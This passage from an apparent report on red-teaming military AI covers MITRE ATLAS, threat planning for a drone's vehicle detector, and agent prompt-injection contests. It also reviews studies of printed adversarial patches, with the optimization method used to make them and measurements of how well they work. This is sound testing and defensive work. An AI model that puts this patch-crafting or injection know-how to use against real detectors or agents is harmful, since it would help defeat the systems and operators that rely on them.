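Most of the companies that Cunningham and Dotter thank are banks, security firms and technology suppliers, such as JPMorganChase, CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Booz Allen Hamilton is one of the few with a large military business. These companies contribute the attacks they see, so ATLAS probably covers attacks on office software better than attacks on sensors in the field. A technique may therefore be common against military systems even if ATLAS has few cases of it.

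MITRE has also used the catalogue to find out which steps attackers depend on. In February 2026 it investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can carry out tasks across a user's systems without constant supervision (MITRE, 2026). Analysts matched the reported incidents to ATLAS techniques and mitigations, and traced the sequence of each attack to identify these steps, which *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls "chokepoint techniques". They are good candidates for early testing because a defense at one of them can block several attacks.

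### Starting from an adversary

ATLAS lists what attackers can do, but users must decide which attackers matter. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) think, in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, written largely at the SEI, that AI testers should learn from cybersecurity how to make that choice. They argue that AI red teaming is a specialized form of cyber red teaming and that the two kinds of red team should work together.

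Their main reason is that most AI systems consist of a model surrounded by ordinary software. Attackers look for the weakest part, whether or not it is AI, so a team that tests only the model or only the software is not imitating an attacker. Cyber red teams also have decades of practice in modeling threats, agreeing on rules and reporting flaws, and extending that practice would take fewer resources than building a new one.

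Sinha and colleagues cite as evidence an earlier review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported a planning stage before the attack, a scan of the surrounding system or the exploitation of ordinary software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, since commercial and military teams rarely publish and an AI red team may plan carefully but not report it.

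Some researchers argue instead that AI is fundamentally different from other software and needs its own disclosure centers and reward programs for finding flaws. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a technology that is still changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest path whatever the system is made of, and that combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system.

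The reply is convincing for agents, which are dangerous mainly because of the software they can operate. It is weaker for a drone's detector, because a printed pattern can fool it without exploiting a software flaw, and a cyber red team may know nothing about cameras or paint. The paper partly allows for this by recommending that cyber teams add AI expertise. The SEI's background probably explains why its researchers see AI security as an extension of software security.

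Their planning advice is useful even to someone who rejects the larger argument. Testers should write down a threat model that describes the goals, resources and habits of a particular attacker or type of attacker, base it on intelligence, and update it. They should then choose targets by considering how much damage an attack would do and how likely someone is to carry it out.

Before the test, the testers and the organization that owns the system should also agree on rules of engagement. These cover the scope, the threat model, legal protection, prohibited actions, and when and to whom the testers will disclose their findings. The owner defines the goals and specifies the evidence it wants, such as reports or demonstrations. The testers contribute their experience and stay within the agreed limits.

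Sinha and colleagues warn that finding a weakness may not lead to a fix. Programmers can often fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change to the code, but researchers have made little progress in more than a decade of work on altered images that fool classifiers. If the test is likely to find a weakness that nobody can remove, the plan should include trials of the defenses around the model, such as a second sensor or a human check.

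### A threat plan for the drone's detector

This example uses the Army office and its drone from the previous section, and assumes that an operator on the ground sees the detections and decides what to examine more closely. The plan below is an illustration, since none of the centers has published one for such a system.

The adversary is a battalion that needs to move supply trucks along a road the drone watches. It has a workshop, a large printer and a few people who can run published software. It has seen the drone in the air but has never held one. Hamin's draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a new edition of NIST's taxonomy, again sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and those headings suit the plan. The battalion wants the detector to miss its trucks. It can change the scene in front of the camera but not the training data, and it doesn't know which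 model the drone carries.

Several ATLAS entries match this attacker. The battalion could search published research on similar detectors, then make physical countermeasures. These include printed patterns, disguises, decoys, and lasers or lamps that disturb the sensor, according to the copy of ATLAS kept by the threat-sharing project MISP. The battalion could also train a substitute model and test patterns on it without going near the drone. Decoy trucks would act as chaff, which an entry in the copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response center, CIRCL, describes as false data that floods a system with detections and wastes analysts' time.

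The same army would have more options if it recovered a crashed drone and got help from its intelligence service. It could extract the model or copy it through queries, then tailor a pattern to the model. It might also break into the ground station and delete detections, or plant a backdoor through a supplier.

The table scores each attack from 1 to 5 for harm and for likelihood under each adversary, then multiplies the two scores. The scores are invented for illustration. A real office would get the likelihood scores from intelligence staff and the harm scores from people who fly the drone.

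| Attack | Harm | Likelihood: battalion | Score | Likelihood: with captured drone and intelligence service | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and simple disguises | 3 | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Decoy vehicles | 3 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Printed pattern designed on a substitute model | 4 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| Light aimed at the camera | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Pattern tailored to the drone's own model | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
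| Deleting detections in the ground station | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Backdoor planted through a supplier | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 |

Against the battalion, most of the money should go to a field trial with nets, disguises and decoys, which needs little machine learning. Against the stronger adversary, printed patterns become the first priority, and the ground station becomes as urgent as the tailored pattern. An office that had not named its adversary would have no basis for choosing between these priorities or for deciding whether to request a white-box test, which is the right choice if the enemy may capture a drone.

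The scores are ranks, so a 16 is not meaningfully worse than a 15, and it is safer to treat the results as three or four groups. Multiplication also understates rare disasters, such as a backdoor that could disable every drone of the type at once. The office might reasonably pay for one check of the model's origins and training, even though a backdoor has the lowest score for the battalion.

The simple attacks also serve as a baseline for judging the complicated ones. If a net hides a parked truck as well as an optimized pattern does, the enemy has no reason to print the pattern. The pattern matters if it hides a moving truck, where a net is impractical, so the trial should include moving trucks.

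The plan must also define what counts as a successful attack. An attack could count as successful if the drone makes a complete pass without detecting a truck that it detects when the truck is unaltered. If testers instead count each video frame in which the detector misses the truck, they may report a high success rate for an attack that an operator would hardly notice, because the detector finds the truck again a moment later.

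The rules of engagement for this test might allow the testers to place panels on government trucks at a military range and to attack a copy of the ground station. The rules might forbid any interference with the drone's flight controls or the manufacturer's network, and name the person who can stop a flight. They should also specify what the testers do if they happen to find a flaw outside the scope. The section on the SEI's response team covers the disclosure arrangements, which determine who learns of that flaw and when.

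### Language models and agents

Planners have more evidence about the likelihood of attacks when the system is an agent. TECH+'s *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, a public database of 354 security incidents involving AI agents from December 2024 to September 22, 2026. The compilers confirmed actual harm in 127 of them (36 percent). The records include stolen credentials, indirect prompt injection and the use of agents to carry out attacks. Such a database shows which attacks are common among those that become public, but not how often attackers tried and failed or what happens on military networks.

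Contests are another source of attacks to test. On October 14, 2026, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) announced the AI Breach Challenge, which it is organizing with MITRE. They planned the first contest for December 16 and 17 at George Mason University in Arlington, Virginia. The Japanese news report *NICTと米MITRE、AIエージェントの弱点探す競技会を12月に米国で 初回はメール代行AI* (日本時事新聞, 2026) gives details from NICT's announcement and the contest's official site.

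The target is an agent in a simulated workplace. Its user has authorized it to read, write and send email, manage calendar appointments and look up contacts. Teams of two to four people have 24 hours, from noon to noon, to make it do things it should not or to reach protected information. The organizers say they will publish the teams' tasks and the scoring criteria before the contest. Entry is free, and contestants need no experience in security or AI.

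Under the preliminary rules, which resemble rules of engagement, contestants may not attack anything outside the contest systems. If they get in by an unintended route, they must report it and not exploit it. They may use AI tools, but the registered members must lead the work. Security NEXT's *NICTとMITRE、AIエージェントの脆弱性探索競技を12月に開催* (2026) confirms that the environment is isolated and that teams must attend in person at the start and finish.

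NICT wants to learn from the contest which attacks work on agents connected to office tools, and how well existing defenses work against them. The organizers may publish a report afterward but have not promised to. They plan later contests on other uses of agents. The contest grows out of an existing relationship between NICT and MITRE. A MITRE engineer spoke at a workshop that NICT (2026) described in January, and NICT's AI security center already uses MITRE's framework to classify attacks.

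The closest precedent is *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest built around a simulated email assistant. Contestants played an attacker who could only email the user and had to use that email to make the assistant perform an action. This restriction made the contest a reasonable imitation of an attack by an outsider with no account on the network. The AI Breach Challenge lets contestants reach the agent through the mail, calendar and contacts systems, so it may reveal more kinds of attack.

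A much larger contest shows how misleading a single success rate can be. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports on a month in which expert red teamers submitted 1.8 million prompt injection attacks, trying to make agents running on 22 language models break their policies. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3.3 percent, succeeded. The organizers then built a benchmark from the data, and its attacks succeeded against the tested agents nearly 100 percent of the time.

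The two figures describe different attackers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3.3 percent chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 97 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures and reuse what works, but repeated attempts still make a success much more likely. A plan for testing an agent should state how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can see the results. An outsider who plants text on a website may get many attempts without seeing any of the results.

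CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the NIST center that studies advanced AI, calls such contests a unique way to assess how AI systems withstand adversarial pressure. They are good at finding attack methods that a small team would miss, but less helpful for judging which methods a particular enemy would use, because the contestants are volunteers competing for points. A military office could take the successful methods as candidates for its test plan and then rank them by how likely its own adversary is to use them.

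### How plans go wrong

Testers often choose attacks because they are easy to run. Software libraries contain many attacks that alter the pixels of stored images, and a tester can run them against the drone's detector in an afternoon. The success rate will probably be high, but it is weak evidence of whether the battalion's trucks would get through, because the battalion cannot edit the pixels in the drone's camera. A pixel attack can still serve as a quick worst-case measurement or a first step toward a printed pattern, as long as the report does not present it as a field result.

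Sinha and colleagues find the same fault in research on jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to produce forbidden material. Critics of that research say that an attacker could sometimes find the same material with a web search, and that researchers pursue small gains in success rate without asking what harm would follow. The equivalent mistake in a military test would be to work for months to get a chatbot to reveal a fact that the enemy could read in a public manual.

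A test can also fail because the team looks only at the model. MITRE's 2024 memo describes the target as the whole system, including the people who work with the AI and every part of its supply chain. For the drone, this means the operator, the ground station, the radio link and the company that supplied the original model. An office that hires only machine learning specialists will tend to get findings about the model and few about these other parts.

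Using ATLAS as a checklist creates the opposite problem, a plan that covers many attacks but doesn't rank them. The consultancy Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) warns that without a shared vocabulary, teams overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise", and recommends ATLAS as a remedy. The catalogue does give testers common names for attacks, but teams can also treat it as a checklist. CyberDefenders advises teams to go through the matrix tactic by tactic and ask what an attacker could do at each step. This helps them avoid missing something, but a team in a hurry can do it without thinking about any real attacker.

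A contractor might, for example, report 50 percent coverage after testing 85 of the 170 techniques and sub-techniques. That figure means almost nothing, because many entries, such as prompt injection, do not apply to a vehicle detector, and the 85 could leave out the physical countermeasures that the battalion would try first. ATLAS is also a record of what people have published or reported, so it may not contain a method an enemy has developed in secret.

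Someone judging a finished test should ask for the threat model and check that the testers wrote it before they saw the results. The report should also list the attacks the testers considered but left out, with reasons. According to MITRE's memo, red teaming and repairs make a system "safer" in the areas the testers examined, but not "safe" in general. Because MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, the plan should record which release the testers used. Otherwise, a later reader cannot tell whether they rejected an attack or used a release that did not yet include it.

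## Testing cameras against printed patterns: APL and MITRE

The threat plan for the drone's detector scored printed patterns low against the battalion and high against an enemy with a captured drone. Both scores were based on guesses about how well such patterns work outside a laboratory. APL and MITRE published early measurements between 2019 and 2021. RAND researchers then questioned how much the attacks matter in war, and in 2025 and 2026 university researchers measured how well printed patches work at different distances and angles and in different light, including from the air.

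### How a patch is made

A printed patch has to work in images nobody has taken yet. The standard method, expectation over transformation, therefore looks for the pattern that does best on average over many simulated views. At APL, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, write the search as

p* = argmax_p E_{x∼X, t∼T} [ P(y′ | A(t(p), x)) ]

- p is a candidate pattern, and p* is the best one the search finds.
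- x is an ordinary picture drawn from a collection X.
- t is one change of view, drawn from a range T of rotations, sizes and positions, and t(p) is the pattern after that change.
- A pastes the changed pattern into the picture.
- P(y′ | …) is the probability that the model gives the result the attacker's chosen label, y′.
- E is the average over all the pictures and changes of view.

A computer starts with a rough pattern, pastes it into a batch of pictures at random sizes and angles, works out which changes to the pattern would raise the average score across the batch, and repeats. To hide a truck, the attacker instead lowers the detector's confidence that any object is there. Woo and Lee (2026) do this for cars seen from above in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They also penalize colors that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt color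 changes between neighboring pixels.

Someone judging a test should look first at T, the testers' assumptions about how the camera will see the patch. If the drone flies outside the range they assumed, a failed attack may show only that those assumptions were wrong.

### APL's patch experiments

Fendley and colleagues set out to measure how much T matters. They made and tested their patches on the same widely used image classifier, ResNet-50, so these were white-box tests, close to the best case for an attacker. In each experiment they picked 100 target labels, made a patch for each, and pasted each patch into 512 test images without printing it.

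Patch size had the largest effect on success, which fell steeply once the patch was narrower than about 30 percent of the image's edge. Patches optimized at large sizes remained more effective when shrunk than small ones did when enlarged, probably because a large patch depends less on individual pixels.

The paper's title refers to its results on rotation. A patch optimized for a narrow range of angles worked very well inside that range and badly outside it. A patch optimized for every angle worked better on average but had a lower peak, which the researchers called "jack-of-all-trades, master of none". They suggest that a shape that works upright interferes with one that works upside down, so the search produces shapes that work moderately well at all angles.

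Placing the patch over the region the model relied on most gave only a slight gain, which was not statistically significant. The choice of target label mattered far more than position. With random placement, patches for the 15 most effective labels succeeded 95 percent of the time on average, compared with 84 percent for 15 middling labels and 35 percent for the 15 least effective. "Banjo" reached 98 percent and "alp" only 6 percent, so a tester who tries a single label could report almost any success rate.

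Large patches work best but are easy to notice, so the team also designed semitransparent ones. They optimized a mask along with the pattern, giving each pixel an opacity between 0 and 1, and used the total opacity as a measure of obtrusiveness. A large patch at half opacity counts the same as a solid patch of half the area. At equal obtrusiveness, large, faint patches worked better overall than small, solid ones. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't measure what a person would notice, and nobody had yet checked whether a printed version would work.

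A later APL study moved the camera in three dimensions. Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), in *Patch Attack Invariance*, tested yaw (turning the patch away from the camera), roll (spinning it in its own plane) and distance. They again pasted patches digitally, this time warping each one as a real camera would see it. To compare patches over a whole range of views, they defined mean attack success over transformations (mAST):

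mAST = (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} [ 1/(β − α) ] ∫_α^β S_c(φ) dφ

Here φ is the angle or distance under test, and α and β are the ends of its range. S_c(φ) is the success rate of the patch for label c at φ, C is the set of target labels, and |C| is the number of labels. The integral averages each patch's success over the range, and the sum averages over labels. A score of 1 means every patch worked in every view.

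The table gives scores for patches optimized for a single view and for the widest range of views the team tried. Each group contains five target labels, sorted by how well they had worked in earlier trials.

| Change of view | Range used to make the patch | Strong labels | Middling labels | Weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | none | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
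| Roll | none | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Roll | ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | fixed at 7 units | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 units | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

Preparing patches for more rotations raised the average in almost every case. This is consistent with the earlier study, despite seeming to contradict it, because mAST measures only the average. Patches made without rotation came close to 100 percent when upright, while middling patches made for every rotation stayed between 40 and 80 percent. A drone circling overhead may see a truck at any rotation, so an enemy would probably accept the lower peak. If the drone always flew the same line along a road, the enemy could design for that line and do better than the average suggests.

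However the team prepared the patches, success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees of yaw and reached zero by 70 degrees in almost every case, because a flat pattern seen from the side looks too squashed to work. The tests covered 180 degrees of yaw, so a patch that worked perfectly out to 60 degrees on either side and nowhere else would score 0.67, which makes the 0.52 in the table closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

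The effects of roll and yaw barely interacted when the team combined them. Testers can therefore vary the two separately, which takes far fewer trials than flying every combination. The study left out lighting and surface shape, and it measured average performance, not the worst case. mAST also gives every angle equal weight. A program office could make it more useful by weighting angles according to how often the drone views vehicles from each one.

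APL researchers had turned to overhead imagery by 2018, when Wojciech Czaja, Neil Fendley and three colleagues published a four-page paper, *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing*. According to Woo and Lee, it argued for studying attacks on aerial and satellite imagery. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021), published in APL's journal, summarized the patch work and a backdoor triggered by a printed bull's-eye (covered in the section on hidden backdoors). It describes the work as independent research and development, APL's own investment in understanding the problem.

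### MITRE's photographs of printed patches

For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), MITRE staff printed 60 patches to attack three public object detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet. For each detector they made a round and a square patch for each of ten everyday objects, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers took 1,011 photographs of the patches with their phones, indoors and outdoors. Each volunteer received three random patches and was asked to photograph each one in at least five public places, from various distances and angles.

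The result was the first public dataset of printed patches photographed in ordinary surroundings. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, later included it in a set of free tools for testing and defending AI. *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* (Miller, 2022) describes the tools, which came from DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program.

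APRICOT's patches make a detector report objects that are not there. In the drone example, that is closer to a decoy than to camouflage. Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object at the patch's location with more than 30 percent confidence. They counted reports of the attacker's chosen object separately from reports of any object. The table compares results for patches pasted into images with results for photographs of printed patches, with each patch tested on the detector it was made for.

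| Detector | Chosen object, pasted | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, pasted | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Photographed patches made detectors they were not designed for report the attacker's chosen object between 0 and 14 percent of the time. The 14 percent came from patches designed for SSD and shown to Faster R-CNN. The same patches worked only 6 percent of the time on SSD itself, so some detectors are easier to fool regardless of which detector the patch was designed for.

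Printing and photography account for only part of the drop, because the photographed patches were also generally smaller. They typically filled about 2 percent of the image's pixels, while the pasted patches had scales of 5 to 25 percent of the image. Among patches made for Faster R-CNN that covered less than a tenth of the image, the photographed ones made the detector report the chosen object more often than the pasted ones, 15 percent of the time against 7 percent. Digital and physical tests can be compared fairly only if the patch is the same size in both.

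The "any object" figures also need care. Square patches often made the detectors report a kite, and round ones a doughnut, which suggests that a bright piece of card was sometimes enough to trigger a detection without any optimization. The 100 percent success rate for Faster R-CNN patches that fill at least a tenth of the image comes from only 11 of 344 photographs. Uneven samples like this are common when photographers choose their own shots, and a military test can avoid them by fixing the number of passes at each distance in advance.

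The team also trained a detector to find the patches themselves. Its average precision, a measure that combines missed and false detections, was 0.94 out of 1 under a lenient standard for locating the patch. A version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well, so the detector was probably responding to bright texture. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker who knew about such a defense could likely evade it. Other researchers later added pixel-accurate outlines of each patch to the photographs for work on removing patches from images (*Segment and Complete*, 2021).

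### RAND's objection

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, which runs some of the Defense Department's study and analysis centers, concluded in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. An enemy needs a lot of knowledge to design them, cannot control how the camera sees them, and often has cheaper and better ways to hide.

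The researchers' main evidence is a flight test in which they drove a Jeep Wrangler with printed patches attached around a remote site and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m). They gave the attacker full knowledge of the three detection models. When they inserted the patches digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three. The printed patches interfered at low altitude, in some frames causing the models to detect one Jeep as two objects, but the effect disappeared above about 100 feet (30 m), where the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

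From this they argued that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields at military distances, so only fixed sites could use them. They also calculated that even a patch that worked 99 percent of the time would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video, which they wrote was enough for clever software to reconstruct the vehicle's route.

The flight test is good evidence that success on a computer does not guarantee success in the air. The other two arguments are weaker. The 3.3 seconds comes from one failure in every 100 frames at 30 frames a second, which assumes that failures are evenly spaced. Successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one frame will usually work in the next, and the vehicle could pass unseen for much longer. The patch could also fail for several seconds while the drone is at an angle where it doesn't work.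 Testers have to measure these runs of success and failure, because an average success rate per frame does not show them.

The football-field comparison is based on a camera 250 km away. A sensor for that distance would have a much longer lens than a small drone's, and if it can capture a truck in enough detail to recognize it, it can also capture a pattern covering the truck's roof. The pattern's finer details might still be lost, so the patch's effect depends on how many pixels it covers.

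Zhang and colleagues also found evidence against relying on secrecy to protect models. On a small public set of images, an attacker with full knowledge cut a classifier's accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent, and an attacker with no knowledge of the model or its training data still cut it to 18 percent. The researchers caution that the model was simple and that results will vary. They recommend that the department measure the effect on its own models.

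### What the drone's camera can see

When a camera looks straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

height × pixel size ÷ focal length

Suppose the Army drone has pixels of 2.4 micrometers and a lens with a focal length of 8.8 mm. At a height of 120 m, each pixel covers 120 × 0.0000024 ÷ 0.0088 ≈ 0.033 m, or 3.3 cm. The table gives the same calculation for other heights.

| Height | Ground per pixel | 1 m patch | 4.5 m vehicle |
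|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.8 cm | about 122 pixels | about 550 pixels |
| 60 m | 1.6 cm | about 61 pixels | about 275 pixels |
| 120 m | 3.3 cm | about 30 pixels | about 137 pixels |
| 240 m | 6.5 cm | about 15 pixels | about 69 pixels |

A 1 m patch is 22 percent as long as the vehicle at every height, but its size relative to the image depends on the height, the camera and the software. If the drone's images are 5,120 pixels wide, a 1 m patch at 120 m takes up 0.6 percent of the width, far below the 30 percent at which APL's patches began to fail.

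That comparison makes the attack look harder than it is. APL's model was a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, so a patch had to outweigh everything else in the picture. A detector looks for objects in many parts of an image, so a patch on a truck has to change only what the detector finds around that truck. For a detector, the patch's size relative to the vehicle is a better guide to whether the attack will work, as long as the patch covers enough pixels for its pattern to show.

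The number of pixels that reach the model also depends on how the software prepares the image. Many detectors for aerial images accept only images 320 to 640 pixels wide. If the drone shrinks its 5,120-pixel image to 640, the patch at 120 m has about 4 pixels left and the vehicle has 17, and the model may struggle to find even an unaltered vehicle. If the drone cuts the image into full-resolution tiles 640 pixels wide, the patch keeps its 30 pixels and fills 5 percent of the tile's width. This one software setting could determine whether a pattern works against the same drone at the same height. An office should get the setting from the manufacturer before paying for any flights.

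A slanted view makes the attack harder. If the drone at 120 m looks at a truck 60 degrees away from straight down, the truck is 240 m away and the angle makes the flat patch look half as long. A 1 m patch then covers only about 15 by 8 pixels, at an angle where the effectiveness of APL's patches collapsed. The enemy can respond with a larger pattern. A 2.5 m by 6 m tarpaulin over a truck's cargo bed would cover about 76 by 183 pixels from 120 m directly above, and it would not look out of place on a supply truck.

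### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Woo and Lee tested patches on real cars from camera heights comparable to the drone's. They filmed from a building at about 40 m and from a drone at about 60 m, in sun and shade, and collected 7,351 frames of three cars. One design was a printed sheet about 1.2 m by 0.8 m for the car's roof. The other was a set of strips 3.2 m long and 20 cm wide, laid on the ground around the car. The attacker had complete knowledge of the detector.

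On a computer, the strips worked better than the roof sheet, cutting the detector's confidence by 86 percent against 73 percent. In the street, the roof sheet worked better. It reduced average confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal level, including for moving cars, while the strips reduced it to 43 percent for one car and 75 percent for another. A team that printed only the design that did best on a computer would have tested the weaker attack. The researchers think the strips depend on exact placement and background, while the sheet moves with the car and stays in view.

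In the car park at 60 m, the detector's average confidence with the roof sheet ranged from 21 to 75 percent of normal, depending on the car and the light. These figures do not measure how often the detector missed a car, which depends on the confidence level at which the drone shows a detection to its operator.

The results weaken RAND's claim that moving vehicles cannot use such patches, since sheets small enough for a car roof worked at 40 m. They do not refute RAND's flight test, because the cameras, patches and detectors were all different. The study used only a handful of vehicles and one detector, YOLOv3, whose design dates from 2018. Its digital tests also show why such studies need a random pattern as a control. A random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy score from 56 to 20, and the optimized pattern cut it to 6, so most of the drop came from covering the roof with an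 unusual pattern rather than from optimizing it.

Simulations do not always correctly predict how distance and angle affect a patch. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs and a laptop, and compared photographs of them with the usual simulation, which warps the patch and pastes it into a clean image. Averaged over all views, the simulation predicted 52 percent success, close to the 45 percent the real patches achieved, but the gap was much larger under individual conditions.

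| Distance and angle from head-on | Photographed patch | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 63% | 50% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 60% |
| 1 to 3 m, over 45° | 67% | 56% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 25% | 14% |

The simulation kept the pattern readable in close, slanted views where the pattern on real paper was not, and it underestimated the patch's effectiveness when the camera was farther away. Yuan and Zhang propose building a three-dimensional model of the real scene and placing the patch inside it. That brought the overall prediction to within one percentage point, but it predicted 42 percent success beyond 3 m where the photographs gave 25 percent. They describe collections such as APRICOT as realistic but fixed, since each photograph records only one distance, angle and light. Their own photographs were taken from within a few meters, so the percentages are weak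 evidence for a drone at 120 m, but at any height an accurate average can hide errors at particular distances.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) also measured the effect of light in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They photographed 30 printed patches, designed to hide people, at 3, 6 and 9 m. The attacks weakened in brighter light and at greater distances, with the detector's average precision rising from 60 to 85 percent as the camera moved back. Defenses did worst within about 30 degrees of head-on, where the camera sees the patch most clearly, which for a drone means looking nearly straight down.

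The same team built a set of 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, far more than APRICOT's 1,011 photographs, though they inserted the patches digitally. With no defense, the average precision of 11 detectors attacked with patches made for them ranged from 5 percent for DDETR to 65 percent for YOLOv7. The best defense raised the overall average from 31 to 77 percent, but attacks adapted to the defenses could get past many of them. MITRE's 2019 figures for three detectors are therefore a poor guide to any particular system today, which could be more or less vulnerable than those three.

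A manufacturer that learns of a weakness may be able to reduce it without a large new dataset. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, retrained aerial car detectors on fewer than 1,000 labeled images. They blacked out the backgrounds and put random patches on the cars so that the models learned to rely on the cars' features. Under attack, the retrained models' confidence scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were up to 0.32 higher than those of models with the best earlier defenses. Their scores on unaltered images stayed above 0.90. The researchers report that the gains held with printed patches. Any retest should use new patches designed against the retrained model.

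### SABER

DARPA also notes that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in conditions where they controlled the data and could see inside the AI, so the findings may not reflect how well the attacks would work in military operations. In response, it opened a program called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to proposals in March 2025. According to the call for proposals, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, the program will pay for tools and techniques that a red team can use to assess battlefield AI, including self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the aim as an exemplary AI red team with the tools to do its work.

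DARPA's SABER program covers printed patches. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists them with data poisoning and model theft among the threats behind the program. DARPA's answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), limit the program to AI that labels or decides, such as computer vision, and exclude language models. The program also covers attacks on the surrounding system, such as tampering with the software environment in which a model runs. A SABER team could therefore compare a printed pattern with an intrusion into the ground station, a choice the Army office faced in its threat plan.

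A call for proposals does not name the winners, so an office has to ask each of the four centers whether it takes part in SABER. The competition rules described earlier bar only MITRE's defense center from bidding, although a government office could still give it a task on the program. A center that has worked on SABER would bring recent experience with realistic attacks. It might also favor the tools it helped to build, so the office should ask how those tools compare with a plain net or tarpaulin.

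### Planning the flights

For the Army drone, the tester should first find the greatest height at which the detector reliably spots unaltered trucks. In a test above that height, the tester would count the detector's own failures as enemy successes.

The tester can then choose heights by the number of pixels across the patch. With the camera described above, flights at 30, 60 and 120 m would put about 122, 61 and 30 pixels across a 1 m panel. Repeating the flights with a tarpaulin that covers the cargo bed would show whether a larger pattern restores an attack that weakened with height. If both fail at 120 m on a tiled image, the limit is probably the pattern itself. If only the panel fails, an enemy could restore the attack by printing a larger pattern.

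Each flight should compare four conditions: a bare truck, a plain tarpaulin, a tarpaulin with a random printed pattern, and one with the optimized pattern. If the random pattern does as well as the optimized one, the battalion needs no machine learning, and the office should treat the result as a general weakness to unusual surfaces, which the manufacturer may be able to fix with more varied training data. The tester should also try a pattern designed on a substitute model, to represent an enemy who hasn't captured a drone. The difference in performance between this pattern and the one optimized on the drone's own model measures how much protection the office gets from keeping that model secret.

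The views should cover the drone's normal routes, from straight down to about 70 degrees from vertical, with the truck pointing in several directions. Because roll and yaw had little effect on each other in APL's study, the tester can vary one at a time and add a few combined views as a check. The tester should make separate passes in sun and shade.

Four conditions at three heights in two kinds of light make 24 combinations, and ten passes of each make 240. At two minutes a pass, that is eight hours in the air for one truck, one angle and one season. Ten passes are also too few to rule an attack out. If a pattern fails to hide the truck in all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. After 60 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 5 percent. The office will learn more for the same money if it drops combinations the enemy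 is unlikely to use and flies the rest more often.

For every pass, the report should record the height, the angle, the light, the number of pixels across the patch and across the truck, and the size of the image the model received. It should also give the longest continuous stretch in which the detector missed the truck. With these figures, a later tester can judge whether the result still applies when the Army fits a new camera or changes how the software shrinks the picture.

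## Testing model robustness and other sensors: Lincoln Laboratory

Each flight over a real truck tests one pattern in one scene. Before paying for flights, a tester can test the model alone by altering its inputs on a computer and counting how many it still gets right. Lincoln Laboratory has published advice for the Defense Department on how to do this, along with software. Most of its public examples use ordinary images, although the laboratory is better known for radar and other sensors.

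### The worst change within a limit

The classic evasion attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen answer. A robustness test fixes the size of the change in advance and looks for the one that does the most damage. Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022), in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, write the search as

max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y)

- x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label.
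- f_θ is the model. Its parameters, θ, stay fixed during the test.
- δ is the change to the input.
- Δ is the set of changes the tester allows, usually all those with a size ‖δ‖ of at most ε.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.

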